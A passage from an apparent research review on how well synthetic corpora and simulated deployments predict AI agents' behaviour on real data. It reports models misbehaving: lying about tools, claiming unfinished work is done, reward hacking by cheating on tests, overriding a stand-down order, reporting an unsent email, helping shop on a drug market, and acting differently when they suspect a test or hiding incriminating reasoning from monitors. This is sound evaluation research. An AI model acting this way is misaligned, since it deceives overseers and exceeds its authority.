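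Chaining made the documents more consistent with each other but hardly improved their fidelity. If the first document gives an invented cause for an outage, the later ones repeat it. Flynt calls this consistent hallucination. A corpus can therefore pass a check for contradictions alone even when all its documents are wrong about the same event.

OrgForge's lead of 0.46 in fidelity is large, but Flynt scored its documents against its event log and the other methods' documents against the brief. His calculations of agreement differ even more. For OrgForge, the score is the share of mentions that match the log, while for the other methods it is the overlap between pairs of documents. If one document correctly names Redis and Priya, and another correctly names Redis and Morgan, they would score 1 by OrgForge's measure but only ⅓ by the other, because they share one of three names.

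Even a fair comparison would measure how well the model repeats the facts in its instructions, not how realistic its documents are. People in real companies misremember what caused an outage or copy figures from an old report, so real documents would probably score below 0.996. Nobody knows by how much, because no real company has a complete log of what happened to check them against.

Builders can add faults on purpose to make a corpus less tidy. OrgForge drops about 15% of customer emails, so that nobody acts on them. Era by Eon includes duplicate customers and inconsistent capitalization. In SynthCorp, 64% of tasks involve a fact that has an outdated version elsewhere in the company's documents. But the builders choose the rates, and without real data an evaluator can't tell whether 15% is too many lost emails or too few.

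Realism also depends on the kinds of errors a corpus contains. In SynthCorp's six smaller businesses, 3.6% of operations produced results that contradicted their instructions or data, often because a document gave a wrong figure or code. When a real employee gives a wrong figure, it usually comes from an earlier source, such as last month's spreadsheet, and an agent can sometimes trace it there, which is impossible if a language model invented the figure.

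Simple counts can reveal problems that consistency scores miss. OrgForge's published example covers 60 days at a company with 41 employees. It contains 474 wiki pages but only 53 pull requests (proposed changes to the company's software). About nine wiki pages per pull request seems implausible for a software company, even if every page agrees with the log.

Sutradhar and colleagues also focus on consistency in WinSyn, their generator of workplace emails. They fix the answers to the test questions before generating any emails, and use programs and language models to check each stage for errors. They say they have not measured how similar the result is to real company data. One of their datasets has 127 emails from a project with 22 employees over 117 days, or about one email a day for the whole team. To validate the pipeline, they show that two question-answering systems score below 80% on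 every dataset. That is evidence that the questions are hard, but questions about unrealistic emails could be just as hard.

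## Whether results obtained on synthetic data carry over to real data

An evaluator could find out whether WinSyn's questions are as hard as questions about real email only by giving the same systems both kinds of question and comparing the scores. The comparisons below concern performance, such as how many questions a system answers correctly. They require some real data, but the evaluator doesn't have to decide in advance which features of the corpus matter.

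### Three designs

The first design is called "train on synthetic, test on real". The evaluator trains a model on synthetic emails and measures its score on real ones, s_S. Two other scores help to interpret the result: s_0, the score of the same model without this training, and s_R, its score after training on an equal amount of real email. The synthetic data then supplies a share

(s_S − s_0) / (s_R − s_0)

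of the improvement that real data would bring.

In the second design, the evaluator runs one finished system on similar tasks in both corpora and compares its scores.

The third design ranks several systems on each corpus and compares the rankings. *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation* (2026), for example, ranks 27 search systems on real questions and again on synthetic ones. The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's tau. If C pairs of systems are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in the opposite order, then, leaving ties aside,

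τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means that as many pairs are reversed as preserved.

Rankings can agree even when scores don't. Suppose four search systems find the right document this often:

| System | Synthetic corpus | Real corpus |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 70% |
| B | 78% | 63% |
| C | 74% | 59% |
| D | 62% | 47% |

Every score is 15 points higher on the synthetic corpus than on the real one, but tau is 1 because both corpora rank the systems in the same order. A company could safely use the synthetic corpus to choose system A, but not to claim that A finds the right document 85% of the time or to approve A under a rule that requires 80%. Subtracting 15 points from a fifth system's synthetic score would also be risky, because the gap may differ between systems.

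A preserved ranking can still mislead a buyer. If the real scores were 70%, 69%, 68% and 47%, the order would be the same, but A's lead over C would shrink from 11 points on the synthetic data to 2 on the real data and might not justify a higher price. Rankings are also more likely to match by chance when there are few systems. Four systems can be ranked in only 24 ways, so an unrelated ranking would match perfectly about 4% of the time. With three systems, that rises to 17%.

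### Training on generated emails and messages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the first design in *PersonaTrace*. Their generator invents a person, plans events in that person's life, and writes the emails, messages and calendar entries those events would produce. The researchers trained a small language model, Mistral 7B, separately on 4,000 examples from this dataset and 4,000 from each of several other synthetic datasets, then tested the resulting models on real emails and on conversations written by people.

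The four tasks were sorting emails into eight categories, drafting an email from its subject line and addresses, answering a question about an email, and predicting the next message in a conversation. The table shows results on Enron for the first three. Drafts and answers are scored from 0 to 1 by word overlap with a reference text.

| Training data | Sorting | Drafting | Answering |
|---|---|---|---|
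| None | 27.4% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| PersonaTrace | 61.0% | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| FinePersonas (emails between invented people) | 59.1% | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Emails about satellite near-collisions | 41.4% | Not tested | 0.25 |
| IWSPA (emails altered by text-attack software) | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.39 |

PersonaTrace did best on all of these three tasks, though not on every dataset. For example, FinePersonas was slightly better for sorting public mailing-list emails (54.0% to 53.1%). In the fourth task, models had to pick the real next message from ten candidates. The model trained on PersonaTrace was right 9% to 12% of the time, about the same as guessing. When it wrote the next message itself, its message was closer in meaning to the real one than those from models trained on any other data.

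The study did not train a model on real email, so it can't measure how much is lost by using synthetic data. PersonaTrace supplied about 90% of the possible improvement if real training data would have raised the answering score to 0.46, but less than half if real data would have raised it to 0.60. The call-center study by Devanathan and colleagues included a version based on real transcripts, so it could show that the synthetic ones were less useful.

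The answer keys are another weakness. GPT-4o assigned the categories for the public emails and wrote the questions and reference answers, so a high score partly measures agreement with GPT-4o. On the researchers' private emails, which a weaker internal model labeled, sorting accuracy never exceeded 0.6%, whichever training data was used. Random guessing among eight categories would be right 12.5% of the time, so the low accuracy probably had a cause other than unrealistic training data.

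The IWSPA results show that crude data can be useful for one task and useless for another. A language model rated the quality of the IWSPA emails at 1.53 out of 5, compared with 4.64 for the satellite emails. Yet training on IWSPA improved question answering more than training on any other dataset except PersonaTrace, while training on the satellite emails made it worse than no training. Answering a question about an email may mostly require copying the right words from it, which a model can practice on garbled text. However, the model trained on IWSPA almost always failed at sorting. Builders who claim that a corpus is useful should therefore specify the task.

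### Harder data is not necessarily more realistic

Builders of a new dataset sometimes argue for it by showing that existing systems do worse on it. Yu and colleagues tested four insider-attack detection programs on ChimeraLog and on CERT, the older dataset that experts had rated much less realistic. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that the program flags). The abstract of their 2025 preprint gives an average F1 of 0.99 on CERT and 0.83 on ChimeraLog. The detailed results average 0.93 and 0.76, and the abstract of the published version omits the figures.

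Either pair of numbers shows that ChimeraLog is harder for these detectors, but not that it is more realistic. Mislabeling a tenth of the attacks in CERT would also make it harder, without making it more like a real company. The study did not test the detectors on real company logs, which would show which dataset better predicts their real performance. If they averaged 0.92 on real logs, CERT would be the better predictor, even though its emails are nonsensical.

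F1 also depends on how common attacks are. A detector that catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of normal activity has an F1 of 0.79 if 30% of items are attacks. If one item in a thousand is an attack, which is closer to what a company might face, nearly all of the detector's alarms are false and its F1 is about 0.02. A dataset with too many attacks can therefore greatly overstate a detector's performance, even if every log entry looks genuine.

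Yu and colleagues also trained detectors on CERT and tested them on ChimeraLog, and vice versa. Three of the four detectors trained on CERT flagged everything in ChimeraLog as an attack, for an F1 of 0.46, and the fourth did hardly better. Detectors trained on ChimeraLog averaged an F1 of 0.52 on CERT, although one, DS-IID, reached 0.74 to 0.80. The researchers conclude that detectors trained on ChimeraLog generalize better.

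The difference between 0.52 and 0.46 is weak support for that conclusion. The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that attacks made up 30% of the ChimeraLog test items. For CERT, the implied share ranges from about a third to nine tenths, depending on the detector and the experiment. A program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.50 if a third of the items were attacks and 0.95 if nine tenths were, so the average of 0.52 may be no better than indiscriminate flagging. Both datasets are also synthetic. Good transfer between them would show that a detector doesn't depend on the quirks of one simulator, but the detector would still need to be tested on real logs.

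### One agent with real and simulated customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used the second design. They studied τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests from airline and retail customers, who are normally played by a language model. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models, keeping GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

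The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer than it did with people. It did worse with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty in following the instructions for the role.

Simulated customers tended to be more polite than people and to give more information at once. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1% had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% contained a polite expression, compared with 15%. In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave just a name and ZIP code when asked for identification and needed eight messages to finish, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences, volunteered details and finished in three. The researchers argue that this cooperation makes the agent's job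 easier. Simulated colleagues in a synthetic company could have the same effect if they answer every question promptly and completely.

An overall success rate can match by accident, if a simulator makes easy tasks too hard and hard tasks too easy. The researchers therefore divided the tasks into five groups by difficulty and computed

Σ (n_b/N) · |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|,

where n_b is the number of tasks in group b, N is the total, and the two p's are the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers. The average gap between different groups of people was 0.081, which serves as a real-versus-real baseline. GPT-4o came close, with 0.096, although its style was among the least human. Qwen3-235B wrote much more like a person but had a gap of 0.117. The differences between simulators are small compared with their margins of error, but they give no sign that a more human style makes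 the success rate more accurate.

In a small experiment, researchers tried to correct the style by telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. The model became less polite and withheld more information, as people do, but the gap in success rates grew from 0.18 to 0.29.

The human figure of 63.6% is not a perfect standard either. The participants were playing a role and had no real flight to change. The success rates also come from an automatic check of the final database, and participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check. Because people talked to only one agent, it is unknown from this study whether simulated customers would rank several agents correctly. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents broadly in simulation, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see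 whether the ranking holds.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to imitate text-based environments, then ran seven agents in both the original environments and the imitations. The taus below are calculated from their published success rates.

| Environment | Average success, original | Average success, imitation | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 61.5% | 58.2% | 0.90 |
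| Science experiments | 45.4% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Online shopping | 30.2% | 21.8% | 0.81 |

The science imitation's average score was nearly right, but it put five of the 21 pairs of agents in the wrong order. The shopping imitation's average was further off, but it reversed only two pairs. With a different model as the simulator, the rank correlation (tau) was 0.90 for science and 0.71 for shopping, so the values depend on the simulator. An evaluator should check scores and rankings separately, since neither reliably predicts the other.

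### Rankings of search systems

Research on search offers the most evidence on rankings. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) show how synthetic questions can lead to the wrong choice even when the documents are real. They tested a chatbot's search component on a university faculty's web pages and documents, using 1,851 questions that Google's Gemini Notebook had generated from the documents and 165 that students said they had recently needed answered. The table shows how often the right source was among the first five results.

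| Search method | Synthetic questions | Students' questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning only (ChromaDB) | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Meaning only (Qdrant) | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Meaning and keywords (Qdrant) | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

The method with keyword matching was clearly the most accurate on the synthetic questions, but it had no lead on the students' questions. Tau between the two rankings is 0, although the best and worst methods differ by only three of the 165 student questions, so it is safer to call the methods tied than to say that their order changed. Someone who relied on the synthetic questions would have chosen a method eight times slower than the fastest for no gain in accuracy.

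The researchers attribute this to question length. The synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words, which gave the keyword method plenty to match, while the students' averaged 6.8. The students also asked repeatedly about a few popular pages. A program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would have scored 54.5%, as much as the best search method. The researchers excluded another 157 student questions from the comparison because no single page answered them. The synthetic set contained no such questions, so it couldn't test whether the chatbot refuses when it should.

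Türkmen, Kutlu and colleagues (2025), in *GenTREC*, generated the documents instead. They took 300 search topics from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, and had a model write 96,196 documents, some on those topics and some not. They treated a document as relevant to a topic if the model had written it for that topic. Then they ranked ten search systems on the generated collection and on real news articles with TREC's human relevance judgments. TREC has several sets of topics for the same articles, which provides a baseline:

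| Basis of the ranking | Tau, generated against real | Tau, real against real |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision over the whole result list | 0.51 to 0.82 | 0.38 to 0.78 |
| Relevant documents in the first 100 results | 0.77 to 1.00 | 0.77 to 0.91 |
| Relevant documents in the first 10 results | −0.10 to 0.32 | 0.61 to 0.89 |

On the first two measures, the generated collection agreed with the real ones about as well as they agreed with each other, but it failed on the third. For all ten systems, more than 80% of the first ten results were relevant, compared with 30% to 50% on the real articles, which left little room to distinguish between the systems. This is a serious problem when testing agents, because they may read only the first few results. Artificial text may not be the only cause. When the researchers cut the real collection to the size of the generated one, its ranking of the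 systems on this measure had an average tau of only 0.23 with the full collection's ranking.

Relevance labels from the generator can also be wrong. People who checked a sample of the documents labeled relevant found that 83% were relevant, but the share was only 37% for seven topics about specific past incidents. Much of a company's mail concerns specific incidents, so a corpus builder who uses the generator's labels should check them.

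In *STCALIR* (2026), a collection for searching Algerian law, 11 systems ranked similarly under partly synthetic and human relevance labels, with taus of 0.82 to 0.89. Rankings also shift between real datasets. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (2025) reports a tau of 0.89 between rankings on web searches five months apart, but 0.59 between two snapshots of a scientific search task, even after standardizing the scores. A tau of 0.6 between rankings on synthetic and real data might therefore be adequate in one field and poor in another.

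Systems related to the model that generated a test corpus may have an unfair advantage on it. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found that search systems generally scored higher on synthetic questions than on real ones, and that systems built on the model that had created the test tended to benefit most. The study used only one collection, but an evaluator comparing agents from several companies could still reduce the risk by generating the corpus with more than one model and checking whether the ranking changes.

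### Imitating a private collection

Researchers have long built substitutes for private files, and for some tests these need to resemble real documents only in their statistics. Kim and Croft, in *Building Pseudo-Desktop Collections*, gathered documents and generated queries to imitate desktop search, because the field had no reusable collections for it. Hawking, Craswell and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing large-scale text corpora*, addressed the same problem at Microsoft, where engineers had to test search software for customers' mail and documents without reading them.

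In this method, a program measures properties of the private collection, such as document lengths, vocabulary size, word frequencies and common word pairs. A generator then produces random text with similar properties. The text is gibberish, but it fills a search index much as real text would. In a test with 10,000 automatically generated queries on a collection of news articles, the average search took 2.22 milliseconds on the real text and 1.91 milliseconds on the synthetic text.

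The quality of the results also differed. Hawking and colleagues measured it by mean reciprocal rank, which scores each query 1 if the correct document comes first, ½ if it comes second, and so on, then averages the scores. It was 0.773 on the real text and 0.841 on the imitation, so the search engine looked better than it was. In *Simulating information retrieval test collections*, Hawking, von Billerbeck and colleagues later compared three search systems on several real collections and their imitations. They tentatively conclude that some simulation methods predict results on real collections well enough to be useful while keeping the text adequately confidential, but the accuracy depended on both the system and the collection.

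This synthetic text is gibberish that any human rater would reject, yet it predicted search time to within 14%. It would be useless for testing whether an agent can answer a question about a contract. But the method could help a company let outsiders test the speed of search software on data like its own, because the company could run the measuring program itself and release only the statistics. In 2017, Hawking and colleagues warned that they did not yet understand how much private information those statistics might reveal.

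## Whether AI agents behave the same on real and synthetic data

Search software can run at nearly the same speed on gibberish as on real text because its speed depends on a few statistics that an engineer can copy. But an agent's behavior may depend on anything it reads, so the direct test is to run the same agent on real and synthetic records and compare what it does. Behavioral equivalence means the agent acts the same way on both, within a margin set in advance.

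No published study appears to have replaced a real company's document corpus with a synthetic one and compared how an agent behaved on each. The closest evidence comes from experiments that changed something else, such as the tools, the source of the conversations or the realism of an invented scenario.

### An experiment that exchanges only the corpus

In the ideal experiment, the evaluator loads a real corpus and a synthetic imitation of it into identical copies of business software. The agent, its instructions, its tools and its tasks stay the same, so any difference in behavior beyond chance comes from the corpus.

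It is difficult to keep the tasks the same across real and synthetic corpora. If a task is to answer a customer about a late refund, both corpora need such a customer. The evaluator could plant the same messages in both, changing only the names, but messages written by a language model may blend into a synthetic mailbox and stand out in a real one. That would make the real mailbox look more like a trap. It may be better to have the generator re-create situations that occurred in the real company, working from a summary of each.

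An agent with access to a real company's systems could also do damage. Sadon and colleagues put a gateway between the agent and their simulated business software, and it would also work with real software. The gateway lets the agent read everything, blocks every attempt to change a record or send a message, and saves the full content of each attempt for grading. In most of their tasks, it reports that the change failed. In a few, it falsely reports success, which may suit this experiment better because a company whose systems reject every change looks suspicious.

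The evaluator should choose which outcomes to compare before the first run, and should record more than the overall violation rate. Two corpora could each produce violations in 40% of runs, with mostly leaks of confidential data in one and mostly false claims in the other. Sadon and colleagues also record whether the agent read the planted message. Otherwise, an agent that resisted a misleading message would look the same as one that never found it. Some of their tasks have a "safe twin", a version in which the suspicious request is legitimate and refusing it counts as a violation. An agent that became more cautious on the synthetic corpus would do better on the original tasks and worse on the twins.

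Agent runs are harder to grade on real data. Sadon and colleagues compute the correct answers from the records that their software generated, but a real company's data has no answer key. People would have to establish the facts themselves, and they should grade runs from both corpora without knowing which corpus each run used.

The experiment also needs to compare the agent's behavior on two sets of real records, using equivalent tasks. The second set can come from another company or from the same company in a different year. An evaluator with only one set of real records can measure how differently the agent behaves on synthetic data, but can't tell whether its behavior would differ as much between two real sets.

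### How many runs the comparison needs

Agents don't do the same thing every time, so the evaluator has to repeat each task. Suppose that an agent leaks confidential data in 20% of runs (p = 0.20) and that the evaluator will tolerate a difference of 5 points (δ = 0.05). For an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true rates are the same, each corpus needs

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 1.282)² / δ² ≈ 1,100 runs.

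With 50 runs per corpus, the 95% margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.20 × 0.80 / 50) ≈ 0.16,

or about 16 points either way. An evaluator who observed exactly 20% on both corpora could therefore not rule out that the agent leaks data considerably more often on one of them. The benchmark by Sadon and colleagues has 41 tasks with three runs each, or 123 runs per model. Repeating it on a second corpus would leave a margin of about 10 points for each model.

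These figures treat all runs as independent. If the effect of the corpus varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 15 points, the evaluator needs nearly 80 different tasks to show equivalence within 5 points, however often the agent repeats each one.

The evaluator also has to test each agent separately, because a result that holds on average may not hold for every model, as in the permissions study by Zhao and Lin.

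### Why the experiment is missing

The main obstacle to comparing agents' behavior on real and synthetic data is access to real records. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) tested agents that audit accounts, using bundles of ten linked financial documents from a fictional manufacturer. According to the paper, controlled experiments on clients' financial documents are not permitted. The study also required knowing exactly which errors the documents contained, which is possible when a program has inserted them.

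Zhang and colleagues compared the contents of their synthetic bank database with those of its real Czech counterpart, but not the behavior of agents using them. They could have run a smaller version of the experiment by having an agent answer the same questions about both databases.

*MANIGUARD* (2026) made a close equivalent of this comparison in robotics. It tested three robot-control programs in a simulation and on a physical robot arm, using matching tasks such as opening a drawer without hitting the objects in front of it. It covered 12 combinations of program, scene and condition, with 30 attempts at each in simulation and 30 in reality. The correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for success and 0.88 for success without a safety violation. In both settings, one program knocked over the same object before opening the drawer.

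The study concludes that simulation predicts which program is safer but not how unsafe each program is. The evidence that it predicts which is safer is weaker than the correlations suggest. With only three programs, a high correlation over 12 combinations could arise partly because some scenes are harder than others in both settings. An office agent, unlike a robot arm, may also behave differently because it recognizes a simulation.

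### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

The closest large-scale case is a method that OpenAI published in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested whether a model's behavior in simulated use predicts its behavior after release. The method works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model and remove identifying information.
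2. Cut each conversation after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Use another model to count how often the responses contain each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as inventing the results of a tool.
5. After the release, apply the same count to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They finalized the forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the actual rates, and made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

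Across 60 pairs of forecast and actual rates, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Forecasts and actual rates rose together, but the correlation would be 1 even if every forecast were a tenth of the true rate, so the typical error is more informative. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the work, gives a median error of 1.5 times, equivalent to predicting either 15 or about 7 cases per 100,000 responses when the true number is 10.

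Some individual errors were much larger. The table shows five of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses:

| Behavior | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
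| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. Its largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. This behavior was 21 times as common as predicted. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would do it as often as the previous model would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

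Over all 20 categories, the simulation did about as well as that simple assumption. It was closer in 11 categories, but its average score was not better. The simulation was more useful when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Of the 11 categories with changes that large, it was closer in 8.

The researchers also separated error caused by the simulated environment from error caused by different prompts. To measure the first, they had GPT-5.4 write new responses in conversations from its own deployment and compared the misbehavior rates with the real ones. Since the conversations came from the same deployment, any difference came from the simulated environment. To measure the second, they compared these rates with those from the previous model's conversations.

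The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the biggest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that ran the model differently from the live service, a fault they have since corrected. This suggests that an evaluator using a synthetic company should check its simulated business software as carefully as its documents. Even genuine emails could give the wrong result if the mail program behaved oddly.

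In real use, a single model's misbehavior rate for the typical category varied more from week to week than it changed from one model to the next. This weekly variation gives a rough baseline for how much behavior differs between samples of real data, although not all of it comes from users, because OpenAI also updated the models' instructions during those weeks.

Deployment Simulation shows how accurate a simulation can be when an evaluator has the real records. Nearly all the text in each conversation is real, so the paper does not test a synthetic corpus. Its sample contained little of what an office agent would handle, because it excluded business accounts, coding sessions and conversations with attached files.

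### Detection and simulated tools

Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.12% of simulated conversations and 5.38% of real ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% for several groups of traditional evaluations. With more than 200,000 conversations of each kind, the 0.26-point difference exceeds sampling error but is too small to matter.

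The near match is less surprising given that GPT-5.2 had written the final response in both the real and the simulated conversations, and everything before that response was real. The traditional evaluations were also easy to recognize, and the judge mostly relied on obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named "solution.py". The result therefore doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 would recognize a carefully made synthetic mailbox.

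A harder test came from coding agents, which may call tools hundreds of times in one session. Letting an unreleased model loose on live systems could cause the harm that the evaluator wants to predict, so another model has to invent the tools' results. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI's own staff. A judge saw the shared beginning of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. At first, the judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost parity, when the simulating model had access to

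- the original session,
- the code as it stood at the time,
- a database of past tool calls and their results, and
- network services that it could read but not change.

GPT-5.4 also misbehaved about as often when it redid its own sessions with simulated tools as it had in the real sessions. OpenAI describes the rates as "just about" within the error bars. This is encouraging, but overlapping error bars can hide a sizable difference, and the researchers did not set an equivalence margin.

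The study does not test whether the more convincing tools made the behavior more accurate, because it gives no misbehavior rates for the version with the 11.6% win rate. The two results also come from different setups, since the judge compared real work by GPT-5.4 with simulated work by GPT-5.5, while the misbehavior comparison used GPT-5.4 for both the real and simulated work. The simulator could also look up real code and real tool results, which the builder of an invented company doesn't have.

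OpenAI has since used the method on a newer model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the card, internal use differs from customers' use, so the figure is better evidence about risk inside OpenAI than among customers. Some of the drop could also reflect misbehavior that the judge missed, because the judge looked for it in the models' written reasoning, and the card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there.

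### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat, a set of public conversations from 2023 and 2024, can substitute for this private data. They had five OpenAI models write new final responses for about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the models' misbehavior rates with those in real use.

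For the three most recent models, the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average. Across all five models, 95% of predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. This is accurate enough to distinguish a behavior that occurs once in a hundred responses from one that occurs once in ten thousand, but not to tell whether a new model is slightly worse than the old one. In the study by Williams and colleagues, predictions based on recent private conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for those based on WildChat.

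Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times larger in six categories related to agents' work than in the other categories. The six include promising to continue a task in the background and claiming to have finished it. (The overall threefold average must come from a different calculation, since errors of that size in six of 19 categories would push a simple average above ten.) They attribute the larger errors to WildChat's contents, since about two thirds of its conversations have at most two user messages and few resemble long tasks with tools. An office agent's work is closer to the six categories with large prediction errors.

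Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies by having them respond to 10,000 WildChat prompts and having GPT-5.4 judge whether each response contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an auditing tool whose scenarios are entirely synthetic. The WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.973.

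This is the best evidence so far that a fully synthetic test can rank models in the same order as a test with real users' prompts, but it does not show that either ranking matches how models behave in real use. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models separately for each kind of misbehavior on WildChat and on OpenAI's private data, and the average correlation between the two was only 0.57. Those comparisons were harder to get right because they involved closely related models and rare behaviors.

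The paper gives two possible explanations for the agreement with Petri. Both tests may detect a general tendency that extends to serious misconduct, or Petri's overall scores may depend largely on common faults that WildChat also detects, such as making things up or following instructions carelessly. In the second case, the agreement would provide little evidence about rare and dangerous behavior. The comparison also carries some uncertainty because some of the model names in the Petri results were inferred from release dates.

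### Conduct in more realistic audits

If unrealistic tests distort how AI agents behave, making the tests more realistic should change that behavior. Two studies that measured realism win rates also measured whether it does, and their results differed.

Kissane and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 debugging tasks with a test that no correct program could pass, and told the model not to modify the tests. They measured how often it cheated to make the tests pass, which is called reward hacking. Using real system prompts, tools and code made these audits much more realistic but did not significantly change the rate of reward hacking. The rate rose slightly with Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for reward hacking, but the error bars were wide.

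These results don't rule out a substantial effect. Each version of the audit had 50 runs, which, as calculated above, leaves a margin of error of about 16 percentage points if 20% of runs contain the behavior. The judge could also pick out the more realistic audits about two thirds of the time. Kissane and colleagues suggest that models might change their behavior only when they are more than 99% confident about whether they are in a test. If so, improving audits from very unrealistic to moderately realistic might have no effect.

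Ahlqvist and colleagues compared ordinary audits with audits that a copy of the tested model had helped make more realistic. Judges scored how concerning the tested model's behavior was. Scores in the more realistic audits were higher for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and lower for GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6's score rose by about one point on a ten-point scale in one set of about 50 scenarios, while GPT-5.5's fell by about 0.4 points over the full set of scenarios.

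The researchers traced the difference to how the models respond to the same kind of change. The revised audits were less blunt, led up to the harmful request more slowly and ran longer. In one scenario, the model was a shopping assistant on an illegal drug market. The unrevised version made this explicit, and Sonnet 4.6 refused every request. The revised version read like the instructions for an ordinary online shop, with a customer who wanted reliable sellers. Sonnet 4.6 searched the listings and returned a ranked table of sellers, then stopped at the next message. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 refused in both versions.

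GPT-5.5's worst behavior in the ordinary audits was taking drastic actions that nobody had requested. In a scenario at a power station, it found evidence of falsified emission reports, alerted the regulator and eventually overrode an order to stand down. In the revised version of the scenario, no falsified report was about to go out and a manager could still be reached. GPT-5.5 raised a single alert through the approved channel and left the remaining decisions to management.

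In the longer audits, Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it hadn't taken. In one case, it told a director that a compliance notice had gone to two people, although it had no way to send email and had only saved a file.

A synthetic company could therefore overstate one model's misconduct and understate another's, which would distort a ranking of models. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of realism, because the revisions also changed what happened in the scenarios. GPT-5.5 may have acted less drastically because the emergency was gone, not because the audit looked more real. A longer audit also gives a model more opportunities to misreport its work, whether or not it suspects a test.

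In another experiment in the same study, the researchers ran the models inside real coding software in 24 scenarios, which changed the surroundings more than the story. The concerning score rose slightly for three of the five models, with the largest increase for Gemini 3.5 Flash (from 0.31 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1), and fell slightly for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. With so few scenarios, this is only weak evidence about the direction of the effect. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite work on Google's Gemini agents by Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, who made the environment more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave. Measured sabotage fell to almost zero, but either change could explain the drop.

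### Evaluation awareness and misconduct

A common worry is that models behave well because they suspect they are being tested, and that a more convincing corpus would therefore reveal more misconduct. Experiments that directly change this suspicion give the worry some support.

*Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own values bias their answers. When the researchers put a note before each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behavior, models mentioned evaluation more often and their bias fell greatly. The researchers infer that the models probably had not suspected a test without the note, because otherwise adding it would have made no difference. However, the note may also remind models to be careful, so the drop does not show how much unprompted suspicion would change a model's behavior.

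Other researchers reduce a model's suspicion by steering, which means altering its internal activity while it runs. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add type hints, a kind of annotation in computer code, mainly when it was under evaluation. Steering made it write code during an evaluation as it would in ordinary use. This shows that the technique can work, but the study tested it on a harmless difference in behavior that the researchers had trained into the model.

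The results for conduct are mixed. In a forum post, Hua describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing evaluation awareness sometimes increased misaligned responses. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's work on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that inhibiting internal signs of evaluation awareness made the model more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. The summary also describes a comparison of six steering conditions in which more evaluation awareness generally went with more misaligned behavior, whereas the common worry is that models behave better when they suspect a test. Steering can disturb other parts of a model's processing, so neither pattern proves that suspicion itself caused the change.

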